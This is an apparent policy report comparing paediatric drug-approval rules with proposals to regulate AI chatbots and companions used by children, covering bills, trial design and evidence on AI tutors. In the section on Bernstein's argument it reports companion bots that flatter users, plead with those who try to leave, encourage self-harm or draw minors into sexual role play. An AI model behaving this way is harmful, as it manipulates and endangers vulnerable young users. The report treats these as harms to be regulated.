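Under the principle of scientific necessity, even with permission, researchers should enrol children only to answer an important question about children's health or welfare that cannot be answered without them. E11 applies the same idea to vulnerability in general, so researchers should not get information from more vulnerable people if they can get it from less vulnerable people who are able to consent. It also recommends limiting studies of disabled children or those living in institutions to conditions found mainly in these groups, or to cases where the children's condition would change how the drug acts.

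This is the strongest argument in the drug rules for putting adults first, but it applies only to questions that tests with adults can answer. A company can learn a lot about whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice without involving children, but it can't learn much that way about whether the chatbot stops children from learning to write.

### What adult results can replace

Regulators have a detailed method for deciding how much adult evidence can replace research in children. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) describes it, and the FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024) made it final US guidance that December. Researchers compare the disease, how the drug acts in the body, and the response to treatment between adults and children, then plan new studies to fill the gaps. The guideline treats similarity as a matter of degree,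 so a partial match can reduce the research needed in children without eliminating it.

Whether adult results apply to children can depend on the cause of the disease. Heart failure, for example, usually has different causes in adults and children. But when the cause is dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, the disease is similar enough for adult results to be useful. Researchers also have to check that the drug's target is present in children. If a drug works through a receptor that babies lack for their first six months, it will not work in them during that time. The measure of success may also have to change, since babies cannot be tested on how far they walk in six minutes.

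When a disease is similar in children and adults, and the same amount of drug in the blood should have the same effect in both, researchers may be able to use exposure matching. They look for a dose that gives children the blood levels already known to work in adults. The guideline mentions infectious diseases and one type of epilepsy as cases where this can be reasonable.

Suppose a 70 kg adult takes 400 mg of a drug a day. The average level in the blood depends on the dose divided by clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug. Under a common formula, clearance is proportional to body weight raised to the power of 0.75, so a 20 kg child would clear the drug at (20/70)^0.75, or about 39%, of the adult rate. To reach the same average level, the child would need about 156 mg a day, compared with 114 mg if the dose were proportional to weight. Researchers can then check the estimate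 by measuring blood levels in a fairly small group of children.

The formula does not work well for newborns, whose liver and kidneys are immature. E11 gives the example of chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that newborns could not clear fast enough, so it built up and caused a dangerous condition called grey baby syndrome. But E11 also notes that newborns may be less susceptible than older patients to some harms, such as kidney damage from another group of antibiotics.

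Safety is harder to extrapolate from adults to children than effectiveness. Regulators once generally refused to accept adult safety data in place of children's. E11A now allows adult data to reduce the amount of new research, but calls for more data on children when a drug belongs to a new class, has a known age-related risk, or becomes toxic at a dose only slightly above the effective one. Corticosteroids, for instance, can slow a child's growth, which no study of fully grown adults could show. The FDA's 2023 draft says that establishing safety in children almost always requires giving them the drug. It highlights effects on behaviour, cognition and growth as hard to predict from adults. Effects on behaviour and cognition are also among the main worries about chatbots.

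Adult studies can still help answer questions about children's safety. In 2012 the FDA warned against using sildenafil for children with high blood pressure in the lungs, after a trial in which children on high doses died more often. In 2023 the FDA approved it for children, reassured by a safety study in adults.

E11A also strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials, or studying them in parallel, when the disease, the drug's action and the response are similar enough in adolescents and adults. One reason is that waiting can make the research harder. Once a drug is on sale for adults, doctors may prescribe it to adolescents too, and families then have less reason to join a trial. Chatbot researchers face a similar problem, because it is already difficult to find a group of teenagers who have never used a chatbot.

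### Laws that require or reward the studies

Companies have little commercial reason to study a drug in children if most of its sales come from adults, so Congress has both required and rewarded these studies. The FDA issued a regulation in 1998 requiring studies in children, but a court suspended it in 2002. Congress restored many of its requirements the next year in the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA).

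The Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, or for a new use, form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug. The company must provide enough data to judge safety, effectiveness and dose in every relevant age group, using a suitable form of the drug for each, such as a liquid for children who cannot swallow tablets. The FDA can waive or defer the studies, and drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt. Since August 2020, this exemption has not covered new adult cancer drugs whose molecular target also matters in a childhood cancer.

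A company normally has to submit its plan for studying children within 60 days of its end-of-phase-2 meeting with the FDA, before it can sell the drug to anyone. But E11 says research in children should not delay a drug's availability to adults. When the FDA defers the studies in children, they finish after the adult launch, often years later.

The reward comes from the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA) of 2002, which renewed an incentive that Congress had created in 1997. A company that completes the studies the FDA requests gets six more months of protection from competitors. For a drug with sales of $2 billion a year, that could protect up to $1 billion in revenue. The company has to answer the FDA's questions with sound research, but it gets the extension even if the studies show that the drug doesn't work in children or that they should not take it.

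PREA covers only the uses for which the company seeks or already has approval. Under the BPCA, the FDA can also request studies of other uses that might help children. Congress made both programmes permanent in 2012. Even so, the FDA wrote in 2023 that many drugs widely used in children were still labelled as not established to be safe and effective for them.

### Where the comparison with software holds and fails

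Much of this reasoning applies to chatbots. A company should learn what it can from adults, study children where adult results are uninformative, and compare the benefits with the alternatives those children actually have. Some of the measurements would carry over, since E11 suggests tracking school attendance and performance to detect a drug's effects. The FDA advises companies to consider starting studies in children early if many children are likely to use a drug once it is available to adults. Many teenagers already use chatbots, which is a good argument for studying teenage users now, but not for giving every child access.

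The legal protections mostly do not carry over to AI. The FDA's rules cover research on products it regulates, and a parallel set covers research that the US health department conducts or funds. A company that pays for its own study of an ordinary chatbot can fall outside both.

Medical devices are a closer comparison to chatbots than drugs are. The 2022 draft says devices raise different problems from drugs because their technology, and the ways they use it, vary so much. It allows a single main study to include both adults and children, and sometimes allows results from one age group to be applied to another. A chatbot company could similarly enrol adults and older teenagers in one trial, with enough teenagers to show whether they respond differently.

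But a chatbot has no fixed dose. Researchers can count the hours a child spends with it, but an hour of algebra is a different exposure from an hour of talk about self-harm. The child also decides how long to continue, and the product may encourage longer use. Exposure matching depends on a quantity that has roughly the same effect in both groups, and nobody has identified one for chatbots.

Frequent updates cause another difficulty. A tablet approved today should contain the same active ingredient in five years, but a company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times during a trial, so the version tested may no longer be in use when the trial ends. The results could still be useful if the harm came from features that persist, such as memory of past conversations or a simulated personality. For medical devices, the FDA has a partial solution called a predetermined change control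 plan, which lets a maker get certain future changes authorised in advance. MedTech Dive reported that finalising guidance on these plans was among the FDA's top device priorities for the 2026 financial year. Such a plan would suit a change that the company can specify and test, but it would be less useful for a new model whose effect on a lonely teenager the company cannot predict.

Most of the drugs discussed here also require a prescription. A doctor can refuse to prescribe one to a particular patient, lower the dose or arrange a check-up, even when the label contains little information about children. In Luna's terms, the doctor can respond to a patient's layers of vulnerability. A chatbot user needs only an account, and the chatbot company has nobody in the doctor's role.

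Finally, a drug company applies for approval to treat a stated condition, which determines which patients to study and what counts as a benefit. A general chatbot has no comparable stated purpose. The same child may use it for help with fractions, a rash and a quarrel with a friend, and the balance of risk and benefit may differ each time. Anyone who wants regulators to approve chatbots as they approve drugs, as Bernstein proposes for companions, must first decide which use the company has to prove safe.

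## The case for proving safety before children get access

Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that companies should have to prove companion chatbots safe before selling them. Her brief for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, proposes a process similar to drug approval. It would cover specialised apps such as Replika and the companion features of general products such as ChatGPT, but not chatbots that only plan holidays or explain phone plans.

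Bernstein sorts the harms into three layers, each describing something wrong with a product. (Luna's layers describe a person's circumstances.) One is a lack of guardrails. Some bots have encouraged users to hurt themselves, drawn minors into sexual role play or induced psychosis. Another is design that keeps people talking, because many of the companies depend on keeping users engaged. Their bots speak in a human voice, remember earlier conversations, invent a past for themselves and flatter the user, and some plead with users who try to leave. Bernstein thinks adolescents are especially susceptible to this, because the parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop before the parts that control impulses.

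The last harm is the loss of social skills. Teenagers learn to cope with disagreement and embarrassment by going through them with other teenagers, and an AI companion that is always available and reassuring takes away that practice. Bernstein thinks adults can gradually lose these skills too.

Most existing laws deal only with guardrails. A company can block instructions for self-harm, remind users every hour that they are talking to a machine, and still sell a fifteen-year-old a companion chatbot that never argues. Bernstein therefore prefers rules that keep minors away from simulated relationships altogether, which would also protect them from the other two layers of harm. She doesn't think parental consent is enough, because some children would still get access and many get around parental controls.

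Many clinicians agree with her. Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025) reprinted an open letter with about 1,200 signatures. The letter warns that children "practice connection with machines designed to agree, praise, and never challenge them". The signatories want governments to ban chatbot companions for under-18s and require independent safety testing before launch, with "no more 'ship now, fix later'".

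### Judging products by their effects

US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Suppose two chatbots have the same conversation with a depressed sixteen-year-old. If one company sells its chatbot as a treatment for depression and the other sells its chatbot as a friend, only the first company has to satisfy the FDA. Bernstein wants regulators to consider a product's impact on health instead of its maker's intent.

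This would close an obvious gap but make it harder to decide which new products need approval. A regulator can often infer a company's intentions from its marketing before launch, but the effects appear only once people use the product. Video games and group chats can also affect children's sleep and friendships. In practice, Bernstein avoids the problem by requiring approval for every product of one named type.

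Before launch, a maker would have to show that its chatbot stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report harms and changes in use, such as how many hours people spend with the bot. Bernstein rejects the complaint that this would be too much work, saying companies already collect the data for advertising and training their models.

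She also argues that companies cannot fix the problem individually. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering loses users to rivals that don't, so restraint costs it money until the same rule applies to every company.

Requiring approval also gives a company a reason to pay for safety research, because it can sell to teenagers only after proving its AI companion safe. Waiting has option value only if someone learns something in the meantime, and an age limit alone gives the company little reason to find out whether the companion harms teenagers.

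### Bans as recalls

Requiring approval for new products would do nothing about the companion chatbots children already use, so Bernstein calls recall the most urgent tool. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but she argues that manufacturers cooperate because a regulator could force them to. Carmakers now carry out some recalls by remote update, and a chatbot company could switch off a harmful feature the same way, without users having to do anything. No US agency can yet order a recall of companion chatbots.

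Bernstein then argues that the bills people call bans are really recalls that take an unsafe product off the market for minors until its maker redesigns it. She points out that the FDA sends back more than a third of drug applications for correction and that most companies that resubmit eventually get approval.

The recall comparison fits some bills better than others. When a carmaker recalls a car with faulty brakes, the owner gets back the same car with working brakes. If a law bans all companion chatbots for minors, a company can only bring back a chatbot that is no longer a companion. Suppose a company ran a five-year trial and proved that its companion made lonely teenagers more sociable. Under Bernstein's approval scheme, it could sell them the product. Under a general ban, it would have to persuade lawmakers to change the law, so it would have much less reason to run the trial. The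 comparison fits better when a bill lists unsafe features, such as emotional appeals. Bernstein's example is a New York bill, which the state's legislature passed in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

Her stronger argument is that bans allow time to assess companions before children rely on them. After that, the design is harder to change, and even adults have been distressed when an update altered their companion's personality. "Delay is not a neutral choice," she writes, because in the meantime "the entire population of users serves as the test population". This is Collingridge's point about entrenchment. It supports a ban until a regulator can assess the products, but not necessarily a permanent one.

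### A model law

The *Safe AI for Kids Act* sets out in detail how approval could work. It is a model bill for US states, dated July 2026, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The bill covers any conversational AI system open to the general public or to an audience likely to include minors, so ChatGPT would need approval as well as companion apps such as Replika.

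A state agency would keep a list of at least five independent evaluators and assign one to each company. The evaluator could have no financial ties to the company and could serve it for at most two cycles in a row. Companies would pay fees into a fund, and the fund would pay the evaluators, so no company could choose or directly pay the people judging its product. The agency would write the standards after consulting experts in child development, AI safety and adolescent mental health. They would cover five kinds of harm:

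- harm to mental health, including suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, emotional dependency and grooming
- physical harm to the child or to others
- misuse of children's data
- design and ways of holding attention that are unsuitable for the child's age
- financial exploitation

The evaluators would try to break the chatbot's safeguards, hold long conversations with it and simulate minors of different ages. The public could read their reports.

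A company could not release a chatbot to the public unless the evaluator certified it, so adults would have to wait until a general chatbot was safe for children. This reverses the usual deployment order. A company could presumably avoid the test by admitting only verified adults.

Companies that broke the law would pay at least $7,500 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a deliberate one and $50,000 for one that harmed a minor, though each state could change these amounts. Each affected minor would count as a separate violation, so negligence that affected 10,000 children would cost a company at least $75 million. Companies would also be liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care.

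The timetable needs correcting. Companies with chatbots already on the market would have to submit to an evaluation within three months of the law taking effect, but the agency would have 180 days to publish the standards.

A more serious limitation is that the required tests do not involve real children. Evaluators can pose as a thirteen-year-old to find out whether a chatbot recommends a starvation diet, and they can look for features that might cause emotional dependency. But they cannot measure how often children become dependent, or observe whether children become lonely or lose friends.

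### Bills in Congress

Most of the federal bills would restrict companions or give parents more control over them.

| Bill | Main provisions for minors | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans AI companions for minors and makes all chatbots verify users' ages | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it, 30 April 2026 |
| CHAT Act | Requires a parent's consent for companion chatbots | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
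| CHATBOT Act | Requires a parent's consent for a chatbot account | Senate Commerce Committee approved it, 5 August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Requires risk assessments and safeguards before children get access | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026; committee moved parts of it into the CHATBOT Act |
| KIDS Act | Requires parental controls for chatbots, among other services | House passed it, 29 June 2026 |

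The GUARD Act contains the ban that Bernstein supports. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Northwestern University's Medill journalism school reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0. Civil liberties and privacy groups have called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

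The Miami Herald reported that Senator Ted Cruz voted for that ban days after introducing the CHATBOT Act, which leaves the decision to parents. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz says that teenagers' accounts would start with the most protective settings. Companies would direct suicidal teenagers to crisis services and notify their parents if the family had a linked account. Bernstein would not count this as a recall, because children whose parents agree keep their access. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill is too restrictive.

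The SAFE KIDS Act is the closest of these bills to pre-market approval. It would make companies assess risks and add safeguards before giving children access, and then undergo an independent audit every year, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). But the company would do the first assessment itself, while a drug company has to convince the FDA. The parts of the bill now in the CHATBOT Act include regular reminders that the user is talking to AI, according to the Office of Senator Curtis.

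On 5 August the Commerce Committee also approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit how long chatbots can keep and use memories of conversations with minors. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reported that Cruz wanted parents to be able to extend the limit, because memory could help a child learn a language. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children. Both concerns are reasonable, since memory can help a chatbot tutor a child but can also make it more convincing as a friend.

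The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the bill would let states pass stricter laws, so a state could adopt something like the Future of Life Institute's model. The package that left committee in March 2026 required chatbots to tell children that they are AI and to suggest a break after three hours of continuous chatting, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*.

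The House and Senate had not agreed on a final package by 9 October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Their main dispute is about social media. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would give platforms a legal duty to prevent certain harms to minors, and the House bill would not. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the Senate bill without a full vote. Any bill that isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

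### Age limits in other countries

Australia's ban for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, covers social media but not companion chatbots as such. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for both, with access from 13 if parents agree. Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 required a guardian's consent before a service could offer emotional companionship to a minor.

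An early example of something like a recall came in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no age check and posed risks to children. In 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million and found that its age checks were still inadequate. Because the authority was enforcing privacy law, the company never had to show that Replika was safe for users' friendships.

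### What a trial would have to show

To show that an AI companion does not displace friendships, researchers would have to compare teenagers who have it with similar teenagers who don't. They could measure how many minutes a day each teenager spends with friends in person. Bernstein cites an average of about 35 minutes for Americans aged 15 to 24 in 2024.

No trial can prove that the effect is exactly zero, so the regulator would have to choose the largest average loss it would accept, say 5 minutes. Drug researchers call a trial designed this way a non-inferiority trial, and they call the accepted loss its margin. Each group needs about 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/m² teenagers, where m is the margin and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the minutes vary between teenagers. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a product whose true average loss is at or above the margin to at most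 2.5%. The 0.84 gives a product with no effect an 80% chance of passing. If σ is 60 minutes, a trial with two equal groups needs about 4,500 teenagers in total for a 5-minute margin and about 28,000 for a 2-minute margin.

A teenager without an AI companion may also see less of a friend who has one, so it would be better to assign whole schools to each group. But pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so each additional pupil adds less information. If the trial took 100 pupils from each school and the correlation between schoolmates' outcomes was 0.02, it would need about three times as many pupils (1 + 99 × 0.02) as one that assigned pupils individually, or around 13,500 pupils in 135 schools.

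Even a trial of this size could miss serious harm to a minority. If one teenager in twenty stopped seeing friends altogether and the rest did not change, average time with friends would fall by only 1.75 minutes, and the product would still have about a 44% chance of passing. A larger trial would make the product more likely to pass, because the true average loss is below 5 minutes. The regulator would therefore need separate results for the teenagers most at risk, such as those who were already isolated.

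A review board that followed the drug rules might also reject the trial. An AI companion offers no obvious direct benefit to a teenager with plenty of friends, so the board normally could not accept a risk of lasting damage to social skills. The more seriously a board took Bernstein's concerns, the harder it would be for a company to collect the evidence she wants.

One solution would be to recruit teenagers who already use AI companions and ask half of them to stop for a year. This would not expose any new children, although the effect of stopping may differ from the effect of starting. Bernstein suggests that, after a recall, companies could test their products "on a limited basis" before selling them again. A supervised trial with several thousand teenagers would be safer than millions using the product unsupervised.

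Bernstein's rule requires the company to prove that its product is safe. If no acceptable trial could prove this, the rule would act as a ban, perhaps for a long time. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), an earlier statement of her argument, says that drugs take about nine years to reach the market and medical devices about seven.

### Approval for a product that keeps changing

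Bernstein accepts that a chatbot may become unsafe after approval because the model changes or the company changes how it makes money. She wants monitoring to continue for as long as anyone uses the product, with remote recalls when something goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute would go further by requiring a new evaluation at least once a year, and after any substantive change to the model, its safety filters, its data practices or the settings where people use it.

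This could delay urgent fixes. Suppose a company discovers on Monday that a certain phrase makes its chatbot give instructions for self-harm, and has a better filter ready on Tuesday. The new filter might count as a substantive change, and the model law doesn't specify whether the company could use it before the next evaluation. It would be safer to let companies make urgent fixes immediately and have the fixes evaluated afterwards, while requiring approval in advance for new features such as a voice or a longer memory.

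Evaluators could repeat simulated conversations with each new model, but not a year-long trial in 135 schools. A regulator could use the trial to study the features that persist from one version to the next. It could then use shorter tests to check whether each new model still behaved like the one in the trial, for instance in how often it flattered users or tried to stop them from leaving.

### Enforcement and free speech

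Critics also doubt that governments could enforce these rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy. Bernstein replies that a rule can help even if some children get past it, as long as companies must exclude minors by default. If a company moved abroad, the government could make Apple and Google remove its app from their US stores, or stop payment firms from dealing with it, as the United States has done with online gambling.

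The US Constitution's protection of free speech may be a bigger obstacle. Bernstein argues that courts have so far declined to treat what AI companions write as protected speech, and that rules about flattery or simulated personality concern a product's design. She also notes that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user through addictive design. But the case she cites on AI companions comes from a federal trial court, and higher courts could disagree.

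### Whether adults should go first

The proposals imply different deployment orders. The GUARD Act would let adults keep their companions and make children wait until they turn 18. The Future of Life Institute would make everyone wait for a general chatbot until it is safe for children. Bernstein wants approval for all new companions, including those for adults, though she expects recall powers to be narrower for adult products.

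The best order of deployment depends on the harm. Evaluators can test guardrails with simulated users, so neither adults nor children need to test them first. Trials with adults can show whether a design encourages excessive use. If many adults struggle to stop using an AI companion, there is little reason to offer it to teenagers.

Adult trials are less informative about friendships. If adults with AI companions start seeing their friends less, that is a good reason to keep the product from teenagers, but if they don't, that proves little about a thirteen-year-old. Requiring approval for adults first could therefore rule out some dangerous products before any child tried them, as the early phases of drug trials do. The companions that passed would still need a trial in teenagers, probably starting with the oldest.

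## The case against making children wait

Adults-first rules protect children from some dangerous products, but they also keep useful products from them and can mean that nobody studies how a product affects children. Paediatricians have made this complaint about medicine for about sixty years, and it is the main precedent for the view that children should get AI products early.

### Therapeutic orphans

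Harry Shirkey, the first chairman of the American Academy of Pediatrics' committee on drugs, called children "therapeutic orphans" in objecting to the warnings that companies added to drug labels after 1962. He complained that the warnings deprived children of modern medicines. *Rational Use of Medicine in Children* traces the warnings to antibiotics that had poisoned premature babies in the 1950s and to companies' fear of lawsuits. Some accounts date Shirkey's phrase to 1963, but *A New Ethical Challenge for Institutional Review Boards* dates it to 1968.

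The warnings probably protected companies better than they protected children, because doctors still prescribed the drugs to children. *Current Status of Pediatric Labeling in China* reports that the share of US drug labels with adequate information about children rose only from 22% in 1975 to 41% in 2009. Many paediatricians now say that society should protect children by including them in research rather than excluding them.

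That slogan is an argument for studies rather than for general access. A child in a drug trial gets a planned dose, regular check-ups and a doctor who can stop the treatment. Opening a chatbot to every twelve-year-old would not by itself provide such safeguards. Shirkey's complaint supports enrolling some children in trials early, which a company could do while keeping the product from other children until the results arrive.

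*Rational Use of Medicine in Children* rejects the idea of therapeutic orphans because the idea treats everyone below an administrative age limit, which the FDA set at 16 in 1979, as physically immature. If a drug acts on a sixteen-year-old much as it does on an adult, a separate trial adds little. The same objection would count against making older teenagers wait for some AI products. A seventeen-year-old and an eighteen-year-old probably use a maths tutor in much the same way, so neither a delay nor a separate trial would achieve much.

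### How long children wait for medicines

The best-known measurement of the delay comes from cancer. Dylan Neel, David Shulman and Steven DuBois studied the 117 drugs that the FDA first approved for cancer between 1997 and 2017, excluding hormone treatments, which are not relevant to childhood cancers. The first trial in children came a median of 6.5 years after the first adult trial, and the longest gap was 27.7 years, according to Dana-Farber/Boston Children's *Children with cancer wait an average of 6.5 years longer than adults*. The first approval included children for only six of the drugs, and fifteen had still not had a trial in children. About 85% of the early trials the researchers found in registries were open only to adults, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal.

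The 6.5-year figure overstates what children lost, because the researchers counted only drugs that eventually won approval. Many other cancer drugs failed in adults during the same period, and waiting spared children from those. DuBois acknowledges this defence of the delay, but notes that a drug may fail against adult cancers and still work against a childhood cancer.

Much of the delay in developing cancer drugs for children had little to do with safety. The RACE for Children Act, a US law that has required more cancer drugs to be studied in children since August 2020, appears to have shortened this development by three years, according to *Scientific and regulatory progress in advancing paediatric oncology drug development*. If a legal requirement could remove three years, companies were probably not using all of that time to learn whether the drugs were safe.

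Europe has no equivalent law. *Target therapy for high-risk neuroblastoma treatment* gives the example of olaparib, which European regulators approved for adults in 2014. The company did not apply for a plan to study it in children until 2018, and the studies may run until 2035, so children could get the drug 21 years after adults. In the United States, new injectable antibiotics were approved for children up to 7.5 years after they were approved for adults between 2000 and 2020, and the delay did not shrink over those two decades, according to *Expedited research and approval of medicines for drug-resistant bacterial infections in children*.

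Even when the law requires a study in children, the drug company often finishes it late or not at all. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 new drugs that the agency approved between 2011 and 2023 on condition that their makers study them in children. Companies should have completed 222 of these studies by the end of 2024. They completed 54 on time and 68 late, which left 45% unfinished.

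Unfavorable results also took longer to reach the label than favorable ones. When the studies led the FDA to approve a drug for children, the new information appeared on the label an average of 5.7 years after the adult approval. When they showed no benefit, or failed to show that the drug was safe, it took an average of 8.3 years. Throughout that time, doctors can prescribe the drug to children off-label, meaning outside the uses the regulator has approved.

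*Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* found that companies had completed 38% of the trials in children required in the European Union after a median of seven years. Companies were 89% less likely to complete the studies they had scheduled for after the adult launch. Some of these studies may have been harder to run, but a company also has less reason to hurry once it is selling the drug.

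A chatbot company that promised to release its product to adults now and study teenagers later would face the same temptation. One excuse drug companies have is that children with a rare infection are hard to find, but a chatbot company could easily find children willing to try its product. A regulator that wanted adults to go first could require the company to start studying teenagers before the adult launch, or bar it from selling to adults if it had not finished the study by a set date.

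### Earlier inclusion

The Pediatric Inclusion Alliance, an American coalition, wants children included in drug and device trials as early as possible "without compromising safety". In April 2026 it wrote to the FDA about draft guidance on treatments that correct a particular patient's genetic fault (Pediatric Inclusion Alliance, 2026). Officials had promoted the guidance with the story of Baby KJ, an infant who received the first personalised gene therapy. But the draft mentioned children only twice, both times to remind companies of rules they already had to follow.

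The Alliance argues that most rare diseases begin in childhood and that many do irreversible damage if treatment is delayed. It cites spinal muscular atrophy, which destroys the nerves that control muscles, as one of several conditions in which treating children before the disease progresses has changed their lives. It wants the FDA to explicitly encourage including children early in trials, give examples of the laboratory evidence that would justify doing so, and accept proof that builds up over several years when a disease progresses slowly.

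These requests would not remove the need for evidence before a child's first dose. *Demystifying the Nonclinical Elements For Determining "Prospect of Direct Benefit"*, the Pediatric Inclusion Alliance's guide for companies, explains how to justify testing a drug in children first. A company has to show how likely the benefit is, how large it would be and how long it would last, using data from animals, similar drugs or adults. This takes less evidence than proving that the drug works. A company that wanted to offer an AI companion to lonely fourteen-year-olds first would need comparable evidence, and it could not get that evidence from animals.

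### Medical AI made for adults

Software that helps doctors read scans and test results has followed the same path as drugs. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined all 952 entries in the FDA's public list of AI devices as of November 2024. They used a language model to extract each device's statement of intended use, checked the results by hand, and looked for any mention of the patient's age. Of the 948 statements, 565, or nearly 60%, did not mention age.

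Only 42 devices specifically included patients under 18, and five of those were for children alone. Another 102 were for patients of all ages, but none of their public summaries listed a registered clinical trial that a doctor could check for data on children. Because the figures come from these summaries, a company may have tested a device on children without saying so there.

An earlier count by Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 149 devices for children, probably because it included those for all ages. Makers reported testing the software for 28 of these devices on data that included children, and for 22 on adult data only. The documents for the other 99 did not include this information.

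AI software trained on adults often works badly on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran such software on children's scans without adapting it. All but two reported worse results, and results were generally worst for children aged two and under. Programs that found 68–100% of small growths in adults' lungs found only 26–68% of those in children's. Many of the studies used small or unusual groups of patients, and some reused the same scans, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

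These results count against waiting, because years of adult use will not make a product work for children, but they also support it, because a hospital shouldn't simply give children the adult product.

A rule requiring companies to state whether a device is suitable for children could make matters worse. In Policywise's *Beyond the label*, three specialists in children's devices point out that the cheapest way to comply is to print "not indicated for pediatric use", which would formally exclude children whom companies had previously only ignored. The specialists want the rule paired with simpler approval and financial incentives, and they have an interest in the answer because they lead a group that helps children's device companies raise money. Still, the incentive they describe is real, and it weakens the claim that requiring approval for AI companions would make companies pay for safety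 research, because a company that earns little from teenagers can skip the trial and keep them out indefinitely.

### What children could gain from AI tutors

How much children lose by waiting depends on how much the products would help them. The best evidence comes from randomised trials of tutoring, which give the AI to pupils chosen at random.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank paper, tested an after-school English programme in nine Nigerian public schools. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot for up to twelve 90-minute sessions, while a teacher walked round the room. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, 2025), an AI model drafted messages to pupils in five British secondary schools, and a human tutor revised each message until it was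 good enough to send.

The longest trial took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly chose year groups to use Khan Academy, an online maths platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gave hints and questions instead of answers. The pupils were already in daily remedial maths sessions.

| Trial | Pupils | Comparison group | Gain with the AI tutor | When measured |
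|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues | 1,328 randomised, 759 tested | Ordinary lessons, with no extra sessions | 0.24 standard deviations in English | At the end of the six weeks |
| LearnLM Team | 165 | Human tutors alone | 66.2% solved new problems, against 60.7% | On the topics that followed |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 6,902 results, with many pupils counted in several terms | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year | At the end of each of five terms over two years |

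A gain of 0.24 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The Nigerian pupils also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their school's own English exam, which covered much more than the programme had. But they had received up to 18 extra hours of supervised English practice that the comparison group had not. The trial therefore shows that the programme as a whole worked, but not how much the AI contributed.

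Many pupils also missed the final test. About 64% of those offered the programme took the test, compared with 50% of the others, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the results under cautious assumptions about the missing pupils and still found a gain. However, leaving out the largest school cut the effect on the overall test score from 0.31 to 0.16. Pupils who were already doing well, or whose families were better off, gained most.

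The gain in Tennessee was about what would be expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it messages on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Making the pupils wait two years for Khanmigo might therefore have had almost no effect on their learning, provided they could use the practice exercises in the meantime.

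Waiting does more harm where children have fewer alternatives to the product. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier trial in eleven Ghanaian schools in which two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. Good human tutoring raises them by roughly 0.3 on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year. The Tennessee programme cost about $15. The case against waiting is therefore much stronger for a school that could never afford human tutors than for one that already employs them.

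None of the three trials in the table included children of primary-school age. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools, where pupils used it for only minutes a week. Assigning human tutors to encourage them increased use but did not improve their reading. The risk that the seven-year-old falls permanently behind while waiting for a reading tutor is still a good reason to run trials, but these results don't show that today's AI tutors would help.

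Pupils in the trials were also supervised, with a teacher in the room or a tutor checking every message. The designers had tried to make the AI teach instead of just supplying answers, which matters because unrestricted chatbots can reduce how much pupils learn. The results support putting AI tutors like these in schools, but provide very little evidence about whether to give a twelve-year-old an open account at home.

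### Why a chatbot is not a cancer drug

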